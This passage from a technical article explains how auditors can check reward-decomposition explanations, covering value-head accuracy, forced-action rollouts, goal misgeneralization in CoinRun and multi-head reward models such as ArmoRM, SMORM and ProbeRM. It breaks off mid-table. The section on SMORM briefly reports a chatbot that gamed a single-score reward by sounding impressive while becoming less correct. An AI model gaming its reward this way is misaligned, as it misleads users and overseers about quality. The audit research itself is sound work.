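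For small problems, an auditor can calculate exactly what the agent would choose after retraining. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022) build a causal model of the calculation that produces a policy. Changing a reward in this model changes the later values and choices that depend on it. The method is exact for problems with a limited number of steps, but it needs a model of what each action leads to, and larger problems need approximations.

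Otherwise, the developer has to retrain the agent. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) did this for a language model that uses software tools, removing each of five reward components in turn. Without the reward for correct argument values, the model's score rose from 29.0 to 30.6 on one test of tool use and fell from 28.6 to 24.5 on another. Results like these show a component's overall effect on performance. To explain a single decision, the auditor would also have to put the retrained agent in the original situation, ideally repeating the training several times to separate the component's effect from chance.

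Retraining with only one component removed at a time can also miss joint effects. In *FlowDPG* (2026), a robot had to open a case, handle the pods inside and put the case away. Its coverage of the task's stages was 80% without the reward for progress within a stage, 76% without the reward for completing a stage, and 60% without either. With both gone, the reward no longer distinguished an unopened case from one the robot had closed again, and the robot often skipped the pods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise found that removing all the auxiliary rewards together made a language-model agent's training collapse into excessive tool use, but some of its tests of individual rewards were unfinished. Testing every combination of five components would take 32 separately trained agents, even with one run each.

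## Checking the explanation against the agent

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so an auditor usually has to rely on the value heads of one finished agent, and these can mislead in several ways. Their forecasts may be inaccurate. In an actor-critic agent, a different network picked the action. The estimate for the rejected action may be barely more accurate than a guess. Even if every forecast is correct, the policy may be responding to something else. An auditor can test for all of these problems without training a new agent.

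### Forecasts and recorded returns

In the simplest check, the auditor goes through recorded runs and, at each step, compares each head's estimate for the action taken with the return its component produced from that step on. Returns vary by chance, so a single gap means little. Over many runs, each component's gaps should average roughly zero, both overall and at each stage, because a head can be accurate for most of a run and fail at one point.

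MacGlashan and colleagues found such a failure in Lunar Lander. Most of the forecasts matched the returns well, but the landing head's estimate stayed flat after touchdown when it should have kept rising. The simulator delays the landing reward for many steps, during which the agent's observations don't change. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth about 67 when it is forty steps away and 99 when it is one step away. The head's inputs were identical at both points, so its estimates had to be the same.

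More training could not have fixed this. The team added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving, and trained new value models with and without it. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, adding the input cut the root-mean-square error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between forecasts and returns from 0.521 to 0.996.

An auditor can spot some errors without recorded returns. A crash penalty can't be positive, but the estimates from MacGlashan and colleagues' crash head drifted above and below zero once the agent had learned to land. The drift was worst when they cut the agent's memory from a million past steps to 20,000, perhaps because few crashes were left in it. They fixed the sign by capping the head's training target at zero and adding a penalty for positive estimates. This didn't change how well the agents learned, but it made the estimates easier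 to read. An auditor should still compare a capped head's estimates with the returns, since a head that always predicted zero would also pass the sign check.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw much larger sign errors in their HRA agent, including huge positive values for the velocity penalty. They traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, its steps could push an estimate slightly above zero, and the error grew because the estimate became part of the next training target. They doubted anyone would have noticed without separate heads. Before using a sign check, the auditor should confirm from the reward code which signs are possible. In the standard Lunar Lander code, the velocity term depends on the change in speed, so braking earns a positive reward. MacGlashan and colleagues list the crash and engine-use terms as never positive, but don't include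 velocity in that list.

These checks are needed even when the training loss is low. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the value networks of agents that had learned to make a simulated robot walk. The networks fitted their training targets closely, even on new data, but their estimates were off from the agents' actual returns by about 50%. The targets were partly built from the network's own earlier estimates, so a network can match them and still predict returns poorly.

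Critics are less accurate for some language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, stopped a model at nine points in each of its answers to maths problems and had it finish from each point 128 times, to measure its chance of success. An ordinary critic correctly predicted whether that chance had risen or fallen between neighbouring points 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, which is no better than guessing. Other critics are much more accurate. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports a good overall match between the critic and simulated returns on a set of mathematical control problems. The accuracy of one agent's heads is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy of another's.

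### Errors that cancel

A correct total doesn't mean that the parts are correct. Suppose swerving is truly worth 10 for progress and −4 for collisions, but the heads estimate 16 and −10. Both pairs add up to 6. If the heads are right about braking, the comparison looks like this:

| | Swerve, true | Swerve, estimated | Brake | True difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 16 | 13 | −3 | +3 |
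| Collisions | −4 | −10 | −8 | +4 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The car correctly prefers to swerve. Swerving actually gives up some progress for safety, but the chart shows the car accepting more risk to make progress. The errors of +6 and −6 cancel in the total, so neither the car's driving nor the error in the total would reveal the mistake. To find it, the auditor has to compare each head's estimates with the returns for that head's component.

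Averaging over states can hide errors in the same way. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) measures how far a critic overestimates by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes. This is a good test for a general bias, but a head that is 5 too high in half the states and 5 too low in the rest would pass it. It helps to report the average absolute error too, using returns averaged over enough runs from each state to remove most of the randomness.

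### When another network picks the action

Because an actor picks its actions without consulting the critic, accurate value heads can describe the options correctly and still not explain the choice.

The training method determines how closely the actor and critic are linked. In SAC, training shifts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values. In PPO, the actor learns largely from the returns that followed its own actions, compared with a baseline from the critic. If training uses complete returns, an error in this baseline makes learning noisier but doesn't, on average, change which actions the training favours, because the baseline is the same whichever action the actor took. This helps explain how Ilyas and colleagues' agents learned to walk despite such inaccurate critics. The critics were still useful, since agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten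 times less reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that when a method trains the policy on empirical returns, the component values are less closely linked to the policy's decisions. Their influence measure also needs a critic that estimates the value of actions, which PPO usually lacks.

When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, an auditor can measure how often the actor and critic agree by calculating the share of recorded states in which the actor's most likely action also has the highest composite value. The auditor should also record the difference in composite value between the best action and the actor's choice, because a disagreement between actions worth 5.01 and 5.00 hardly matters. For a continuous action such as steering, the auditor can score a few hundred angles with the critic and compare the highest score with the score of the actor's angle.

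These figures should come from situations like the one under investigation, because agreement in familiar states may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a direct test of this, using an agent trained with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Testing on the training levels wouldn't reveal this difference, because nothing lies beyond the wall there and both networks favour going right.

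A critic can also choose actions better than the actor. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that does household tasks in a text game. Its critic valued only states, so they tried up to four candidate actions in copies of the game and had the critic value the state that followed each. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games when it took the action with the best next state, compared with 54.4% when it took the first action it proposed. A version that used the copies only to find actions that finished the task at once reached 59.5%, so most of the gain came from other choices.

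So the critic's values contained information that the actor's choices did not reflect. An explanation of those choices based on the critic's values would have described a more capable agent than the one that acted. When the networks disagree about a decision, the auditor can still show the chart as the critic's comparison of the options, but shouldn't present it as the reason for the choice. Agreement does not prove the explanation correct either, because the actor can prefer the same action for a different reason.

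### Actions the agent rarely takes

Recorded returns show only what followed the actions the agent took. Every reward difference explanation also needs a value for an action the agent rejected, and the network may have been trained on few examples of that action in similar states. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error and says that an estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough nearby data. *For SALE* (2023) describes the value of an unseen action as "effectively a guess".

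Researchers mostly worry about extrapolation error when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, but *For SALE* also reports it in agents that were still acting and learning. An agent that keeps acting will try an action it overrates, get a disappointing result and lower its estimate. But it has no reason to try an action it underrates, except to explore. Rejected actions are therefore most likely to keep estimates that are too low, and a chart of those estimates would then exaggerate the case for the chosen action.

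In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) showed how much value estimates can depend on a network's starting weights. They trained pairs of networks on identical data in the same order, but only one network in each pair, the active one, chose the actions. On 57 Atari games, the active and passive networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active network valued most highly. Their values for other actions were less closely related, and on average they gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states. This probably overstates the problem for an ordinary agent, because the passive network could not try the actions it overrated.

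The passive network did better when the active one explored more at random, which supports the view that missing data was part of the cause. Giving it the active network's training targets helped only a little. New heads fitted to recorded returns after training are therefore likely to have the same weakness. A check that takes little compute is to train several sets of heads from different starting weights and compare their values for the rejected action. If the values disagree, the bar on the chart is unreliable, but even values that agree could share the same error.

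Value estimates can look accurate when checked on the actions an agent chose and still be badly wrong about how those actions compare with the alternatives. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained critics for a simulated team of eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The critics accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's returns. Moghaddasi then restored saved moments, forced one agent to take each of its 20 possible actions in turn, and ran the simulation to the end of the episode. The critics' estimates of how much an action improved on the agent's average were 9 to 42 times too large. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for a hand crew, a bulldozer and an aircraft, as they had before training.

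A critic can predict returns well in such a task because most of the variation comes from the fire. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 between fires and 0.5 between actions, a critic that ignores the action can still account for more than 99% of the variation. Moghaddasi also proves that fitting the returns of the actions taken does not determine the values of the actions not taken. His critics had one shared team reward and no named components, but splitting the reward into components would not supply returns for the actions not taken.

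Large differences between the estimated values of actions are more reliable than small ones. Gao and colleagues estimated the true chance of success for pairs of candidate actions by running three continuations from each. Their critic ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps in estimated value and 71% for the quarter with the largest. When one action succeeded all three times and the other never did, the critic was right in 11 of 12 cases. Three continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success, so some of the critic's apparent mistakes may be errors in that estimate. In a robot task, *RankQ* (2026) similarly found that two standard critics could easily tell successful actions from random ones but had more trouble telling them from slightly altered versions of themselves.

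### Forcing the rejected action

If a simulator can return to the moment of the decision, the auditor can measure what the rejected action would have led to. For each action under comparison, the forced-action test goes as follows:

1. Restore the saved state, including any memory the policy carries from earlier steps.
2. Force the action for one step.
3. Let the policy choose every later action, with its randomness on or off to match the policy that the heads are supposed to describe.
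4. Record each reward component until the episode ends, and discount it at the rate used in training.
5. Repeat many times with different random events, average each component, and subtract one action's averages from the other's.

Repeating the runs leaves some error from chance. If a component's return has a standard deviation of σ for both actions and the auditor makes *n* independent runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

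$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.4^2}{50}}=0.08$$

for σ = 0.4 and 50 runs per action. An approximate 95% margin is twice this, or 0.16. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 0.01 would take 3,200 runs per action.

We can apply this to the car that waited behind the tractor. Suppose that each component has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the test gives these results:

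| Component | Difference according to the heads | Difference in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | −4 | −4.05 |
| Collisions | +3 | +1.60 |
| Comfort | +2 | +1.95 |
| Energy | +0.5 | +0.52 |
| Rules | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| Composite | +1 | −0.46 |

Four of the heads are within the margin of error, but the collision head is wrong by 1.4. Overtaking would have been the better action. If the car takes the action with the highest composite value, the original chart still explains its choice, as it did for the HRA agent at the wall, and the auditor can add that the car waited because it overestimated the safety advantage. If an actor made the choice, the test shows only that the critic was wrong. To find the composite's margin of error, the auditor should first add up the components within each run, because they may rise and fall together.

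An auditor can need far fewer runs by using the same random events for both actions, so that the car meets the same oncoming traffic whether it waits or overtakes. *DC-Ada* (2026), a paper on robot teams, states that sharing random events makes the estimated difference more precise whenever the two outcomes are positively correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the error falls from 0.08 to 0.04, as if the auditor had made four times as many runs.

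Running the actions under the same random events may not be enough to rank them. Moghaddasi did this for all 20 actions and still couldn't establish their order after 256 runs of each. He therefore reported how far the critic exaggerated the differences between them and left the ranking unresolved.

Rare disasters are especially hard to measure. If overtaking causes a crash in 1% of runs, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs will include none. The measured standard deviation would then be zero, making the estimate look exact, even though the true crash rate could still be as high as about 6%. For rare events, the auditor should report the number of occurrences and runs beside the average.

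Restoring the state can be difficult too. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) explains that in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, changing the numbers the agent observes doesn't change the underlying state, so the researchers had to set the positions and velocities directly. Sometimes the record doesn't contain the full state, for example because a parked van hid a pedestrian from the car's sensors. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) studies how to fill in the missing parts with plausible values, and shows how errors in them affect the estimated action values.

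Software agents are easier to rewind because a computer can restore files exactly, but running them again takes a lot of computing time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forced actions to train a programming agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. They replayed up to four decisions per run, once each, which raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. They also reran each task three times beforehand and kept only the tasks with consistent results. One replay per decision can be enough for training, where errors average out over thousands of runs, but it isn't enough to explain a single decision, because each run either succeeds or fails and the measured difference can only be −1, 0 or 1.

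Li and colleagues also skipped decisions where the policy was nearly certain, so as not to force an action it would almost never take. The results of forcing such an action can be hard to interpret. A car that never overtakes may not have learned how to get back into its lane, so a forced overtake could end badly. The test would give a correct value for overtaking once and then following this policy, but it wouldn't show that overtaking was dangerous for a competent driver.

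Within these limits, the test shows what each action would lead to, on average, from one state in one simulator, but not why the policy chose the action it did. Two policies that drive identically would get the same results, even if one reacts to oncoming traffic and the other to the line painted on the road.

### When the policy responds to something else

To separate two possible reasons, the auditor has to change one and leave the other alone. Suppose that most roads with a solid centre line also have poor visibility, so that waiting behind a tractor there really does prevent collisions. The heads forecast this correctly and the forced-action test confirms it. The auditor then runs the car through four versions of the scene:

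| | Solid line | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic | Waits | Overtakes |
| Clear road | Waits | Overtakes |

The car follows the line and does not respond to the traffic. The explanation "It waited to avoid a collision" describes a real benefit of waiting, but not what the policy responded to.

The CoinRun agent had the same kind of fault. In training, running to the right did lead to the coin, so a chart attributing that move to the coin reward would have been correct about the consequences. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic's value estimates for 950 images were much higher near the end of a level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. A value head named "coin" would therefore have given accurate estimates throughout training even though it didn't respond to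 coins.

In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key nearly always led to a reward. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still took detours to collect every key, including those it could not use. An auditor who saw only the training levels could reasonably have concluded that the agent collected keys in order to open chests.

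An auditor can find such faults by identifying features that always occur together in training and testing the agent where they don't. In a maze game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to pursue the colour. Separating the features during training can also fix the fault. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

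A network may react to an edited scene simply because it looks unnatural. If an auditor erases the oncoming cars but leaves their shadows, the policy may behave as it never would on a real empty road. Comparing recorded scenes that differ in only one respect is safer, but there may not be any for an unusual decision.

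## Reading and testing multi-head reward models

Auditors can edit text as well as road scenes, and editing is the most direct way to test a reward model with several attribute heads. A correctness score is a grade rather than a forecast. An auditor who sees a low one needs to know how it affects the final grade and whether the head responds to correctness at all.

### From one score to several

A standard reward model has a single output and learns from pairs of responses, with a label for the one that people preferred. If the model scores the responses *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

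$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The labels record only which response was preferred, not why.

Attribute heads need ratings instead. A person or another language model rates each response on each quality, and each head learns to predict the rating for one quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that ratings also preserve detail that preferences lose. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

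The heads themselves are usually simple. A large network turns the prompt and response into a list of several thousand numbers, its features *h*, and a linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r_k=w_k^{\top}h$$

Because all the heads share the same features, an extra head adds almost no computing time, and two heads can easily rely on the same information.

### ArmoRM

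ArmoRM, built by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has since fallen behind newer models, but it shows clearly what an auditor has to look for. They started with an 8-billion-parameter single-score reward model and froze its weights. They then rescaled ratings from eight datasets to run from 0 to 1 and fitted 19 linear heads to them, one for each attribute. Most responses had ratings for only a few attributes, and they ignored the missing ratings in training.

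Two of the heads measure helpfulness, and one dataset's correctness attribute closely resembles another's truthfulness attribute. The team kept them separate because the raters and their instructions differed. About 200 people in the United States rated one dataset, and GPT-4 rated the other. An auditor's chart should therefore name the dataset as well as the attribute.

ArmoRM combines its 19 scores into one grade using a gate, a small network that takes the features of the prompt and outputs a weight for each head. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The team trained the gate on preference pairs from ten datasets while everything else stayed frozen. The gate is meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and a much smaller one when a student asks for help with algebra.

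The gate doesn't receive the response, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. This makes the gap between their grades easy to split:

$$R(A)-R(B)=\sum_i g_i\,\big[r_i'(A)-r_i'(B)\big]$$

Here $g_i$ is the gate's weight for head *i*, and $r_i'$ is that head's corrected score. If the weights also depended on the response, part of the gap would come from the change in weights, and assigning that part to any attribute would require a further rule.

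The correction deals with verbosity. Most of the heads gave higher scores to wordier responses, and a gate without negative weights cannot penalise wordiness. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each of the others:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across one reference dataset, UltraFeedback.

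A largely overlapping team had tried a more transparent approach earlier that year. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the user sets the weights, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, and the language model learns to write responses that score well under them. An auditor can read these weights directly. ArmoRM's designers considered fixed weights too rigid for a model that has to grade responses to very different kinds of prompt.

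### Working through a comparison

Suppose an ArmoRM-style model prefers response A to response B. To keep the example short, the gate gives weight to only three attributes, and the numbers are made up. A scores 0.10 higher than B on the verbosity head, and the three values of λ are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Attribute | Gate weight | Difference before correction | Verbosity correction | Corrected difference | Contribution |
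|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.050 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| Coherence | 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | | +0.039 |

A wins by 0.039. Without the verbosity correction, its lead would be 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.085, so verbosity contributes −0.046, which is larger in magnitude than the final gap. A chart with one bar for each weighted attribute would omit this contribution, because the gate gives verbosity no weight of its own here.

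The correctness row is more misleading. The correctness head gave both responses the same score, but the corrected figures make A look less correct. An auditor can avoid this by separating the two effects:

$$R(A)-R(B)=\sum_i g_i\,\Delta r_i-\Big(\sum_i g_i\lambda_i\Big)\Delta r_{\text{verbose}}$$

where Δ stands for A's score minus B's. The bars are then +0.075 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness, +0.010 for coherence and −0.046 for verbosity. They still add up to 0.039, and A's only disadvantage now has the right name.

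The bracket in the formula, 0.46 in this example, is the effective penalty on verbosity. It changes from prompt to prompt because the gate's weights do, even though each λ is fixed. If the gate put all its weight on coherence, the penalty would fall to 0.3. The penalty can also decide a comparison, since B would win if A were wordier by 0.19 and the three heads' own scores stayed the same.

ArmoRM multiplies the gap of 0.039 by a scaling factor before turning it into a probability. At the factor's starting value of 100, that gap would mean a 98% chance that people prefer A. Training then adjusts the factor, so an auditor needs its final value to judge whether a gap is large.

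The correction is only guaranteed to work on average across the reference dataset. Scores for legal advice or computer code could still rise with verbosity, or the correction could go too far. It also applies whether or not the words are needed, so a proof that takes twenty lines gets the same penalty as twenty lines of padding.

### Training on preferences and ratings together

Good ratings are scarce. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, most large collections are rated by language models, whose biases the reward model can inherit, while HelpSteer2, one of the few careful human-rated collections, has only 20,000 samples. They favour the human ratings partly because a small model, Gemma 2B, learned more from them than from 240,000 machine-rated responses. But in their own results with the larger Mistral 7B,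 heads trained on the machine ratings did better, scoring 76.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better response, compared with 66.0 for heads trained on the human ratings.

Their solution, SMORM, trains two kinds of head on one network at the same time. One head gives an overall score and learns from preference pairs. The others learn from attribute ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

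$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W_M^{\top}h-\text{ratings}\big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry error, where σ turns a lead into a probability, and the second is the squared error of the attribute heads. Unlike ArmoRM's network, this one isn't frozen, so both terms shape its features. The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

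With 40,000 preference pairs and the human ratings, the average of Mistral 7B's attribute heads rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench, and its overall head rose from 68.5 to 77.8. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using 20,000 rated samples, compared with about 585,000 for ArmoRM.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a link between the two kinds of head. If $r_s$ is the overall score and $r_m$ the average attribute score, then

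$$r_m\ge c\,r_s-\varepsilon$$

for constants *c* and ε, provided that the attributes, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference. They conclude that a high overall score ensures respectable attribute scores. This is a floor under the average, so a response can have a high average and a very low score for correctness. One response can also have a higher floor than another but a lower average.

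Preference training improves the attribute heads' rankings of responses by pulling the shared features towards overall quality. The benchmark only checks which response gets the higher average score across the heads, so a correctness head that had drifted into measuring overall quality would also raise the benchmark score. The gain from 66.0 to 79.9 therefore doesn't show an auditor that any head measures its own attribute more accurately.

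In a kind of audit, the team trained a small chatbot against an ordinary single-score reward model and used SMORM's attribute heads to grade its responses during training. Complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell, which suggests that the chatbot had learned to sound impressive. When the team used SMORM's overall head as the reward instead, all five scores rose. This second result is harder to interpret because the attribute heads shared a network with the overall head. A separate, larger reward model also scored the responses higher, but it gave only an overall score.

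### Five heads and a plain average

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, published in November 2026, go back to a frozen network and remove the gate. Their model has five heads:

| Head | What it should measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, consistent with any material supplied |
| Compliance | Following instructions, including limits on length and format |
| Clarity | Organisation, readability and concision |
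| Coverage | Completeness and useful detail |
| Fidelity | Keeping to the requested voice, setting and premises |

The team first trained 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 as single-score reward models on about 95,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network and fitted the heads to ratings of 18,800 responses. Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, had rated each response from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the heads learned to predict the average of the two ratings. Each head is linear, with its output squeezed into the range from 1 to 5.

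The final grade is the unweighted average of the five scores, so a difference of 0.5 in accuracy always contributes 0.1 to the gap between two grades. An auditor doesn't have to account for a gate or a hidden verbosity correction. The rating instructions are also the same for every response, whereas ArmoRM's came from many sources. However, the team derived all 25 rating criteria from only 70 general-purpose preference pairs, which is a narrow base.

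### Damaging one quality at a time

To test whether each head measures the quality in its name, Wang, Wu and colleagues took 200 good responses and had DeepSeek-4.1-flash write five damaged versions of each, every one worse in a different quality, such as accuracy or compliance. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits so that each mainly harmed the intended quality. The table shows the average fall in each score for the smaller model.

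| Quality damaged | Accuracy score | Compliance score | Clarity score | Coverage score | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.153** | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Compliance | 0.332 | **0.633** | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | **0.929** | 0.673 | 0.578 |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | **0.140** | 0.076 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | **0.174** |

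In every row, the intended head's score fell the most. It fell in all 200 responses for clarity and fidelity, and in at least 175 for each of the others. Based on these results and a correlation test, the team describes the scores as "causally faithful".

The edits provide causal evidence, because the team changed the text and measured the result. They show that the heads are sensitive to the right kind of damage. But an auditor usually has to reason in the other direction, from a low score to what is wrong with the response, which requires reading down the columns. The accuracy score fell by 0.153 when the edit damaged accuracy and by 0.630 when it damaged clarity. The coverage, fidelity and compliance scores also fell more when the edit damaged clarity than when it damaged their own qualities. Only the clarity score fell most for its own edit.

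Based on the same figures, a chart of each head's contribution would attribute most of the fall in the final grade to heads other than the intended one. Damaging clarity lowered the five scores by 3.668 in total, so the final grade fell by 0.734. The clarity head contributed only a quarter of that fall. For the other four edits, the intended head contributed between 27% and 33%. If all five heads measured exactly the same thing, each would contribute 20%.

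Some of this spread may be accurate. A response that has lost its headings is less clear, and if the user asked for headings, it is also less compliant. The team also doesn't report matching the edits for severity, so the clarity edits may have been much more destructive than the accuracy edits. New human ratings of the damaged responses would help settle this. If people also marked compliance down by about 0.86 after the clarity edits, the compliance head would be right, but if they marked it down by 0.2, the head would be responding to something else.

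DeepSeek-4.1-flash wrote the edits for the test and was also one of the raters used to train the heads. The heads may therefore detect poor clarity more easily in that model's edits than in a confused paragraph written by a person. Edits from an unrelated model or from people would be a stronger test.

In the meantime, it is safer to read the five scores together than one by one. An auditor can compare the fall in each head's score with the average fall in the other four. The accuracy score fell 0.064 more than that average when the edit damaged accuracy and 0.130 less when it damaged clarity, which is the expected direction in both cases. But compliance would still look damaged after a clarity edit, because its score fell 0.155 more than the average of the others, compared with 0.245 more for clarity.

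### Correct answers and long ones

Testers can separate two qualities by editing good responses or by collecting responses in which the qualities already vary independently. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach for correctness and length, using right and wrong answers to the same prompts, each in a short and a long version. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them so that a reward model could not rely on differences between a strong model's writing and a weak one's.

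They used these answers to examine Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a multi-head model that was very large for its time. Its correctness score should have been higher for right answers at either length, and its verbosity score should have been higher for long answers, whether right or wrong. The correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety prompts, where a right answer often refuses a harmful request and a wrong one carries it out. On mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

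This could be a lack of knowledge more than a mixing of attributes. The model picked the right answer in only about 60% of the mathematics and code comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, and a head's score can't reflect a difference that the network hasn't detected. Newer networks are much better at both subjects. The test is still worth repeating, because an auditor can check the answers with a calculator or by running the code, without relying on anyone's opinion of their quality.

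Liu and colleagues also give an example of a factual error that barely changed a reward model's score. The model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

If neither editing nor checkable answers are practical, experts can rate the attributes directly. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) trained three heads on a frozen network to grade the questions that reviewers ask about scientific papers. On examples kept out of training, the heads' outputs matched expert yes-or-no judgements 70% of the time for effort, 76% for evidence and 70% for grounding in the paper. A head can score well on this measure without detecting the attribute if one answer is much more common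 than the other. In the paper's human evaluation, experts found evidence in only 12% of the questions written by OpenAI's o3, so a head that always output "no" would be right 88% of the time on those. An auditor should therefore ask for separate error rates on the "yes" and "no" cases.

### How a clear chart can arise from mixed-up heads

A head can match its training ratings and still measure the wrong thing. One reason is that good qualities tend to occur together. If most correct answers in the training data are also well organised, a correctness head can predict its ratings partly from the organisation. It then scores a well-organised but wrong answer too highly.

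Another reason lies with the raters. Someone who likes a response may mark it up for everything, including qualities they barely checked, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a real quality and the rater's general impression, and that the two are unrelated and vary equally. A head that learned only the general impression would have a correlation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1}}\approx0.71$$

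with the correctness ratings, despite containing no information about correctness. It would have the same correlation with every other attribute. Five such heads would produce five bars with different labels and nearly identical heights.

Wang, Wu and colleagues checked for this. For each quality, they removed the part of the rating predictable from the average of the other four, did the same for the heads' scores, and correlated what was left. Each head still correlated most strongly with its own quality, at between 0.59 and 0.79. Five heads that all measured the same general impression would not show this pattern, so ProbeRM's heads do contain separate information. But the ratings came from the same two language models that supplied the training data, so the test shows that the heads reproduce those models' distinctions, which may not be the ones people would draw.

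A learned gate can also divide credit arbitrarily between heads that usually agree. Suppose that a correctness head and a truthfulness head both favour response A by 0.10, and that they agree like this on nearly every pair. Weights of 0.4 and 0, 0 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.2 all add 0.04 to A's lead, just as the two engineers' different splits of one driving reward gave the same total. These weights fit the gate's preference data equally well, so the chart might credit correctness, truthfulness or both, depending on accidents of training.

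An auditor can train the gate several times from different starting points and see whether the same attributes keep their weight. If two heads keep swapping weights between runs, it is more honest to show them as one bar. A simpler check is to replace the gate with equal weights. In the worked comparison, A would still win, by 0.023 instead of 0.039, so its win doesn't depend on the gate's weights. If equal weights had reversed the result, the explanation would have to include why the gate weighted this prompt as it did, which can't be determined from the attribute scores.

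### Inside the network

Examining the network itself might reveal more than the labels do. In April 2026, Nadaf published *reward-lens*, a software library for doing this, and tested it on ArmoRM and on Skywork-Reward, a single-score model. Both networks have 32 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes it. Each of these 64 parts adds its output to a running total, and a linear head turns the final total into a score. The score can therefore be split exactly into one contribution per part, which is called linear attribution.

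Nadaf then measured what happened when he interfered with each part. He ran the network on the preferred response but replaced the part's output with the one it produced for the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed. If linear attribution identified the parts that matter, the two rankings would agree. They did not:

| Type of response pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
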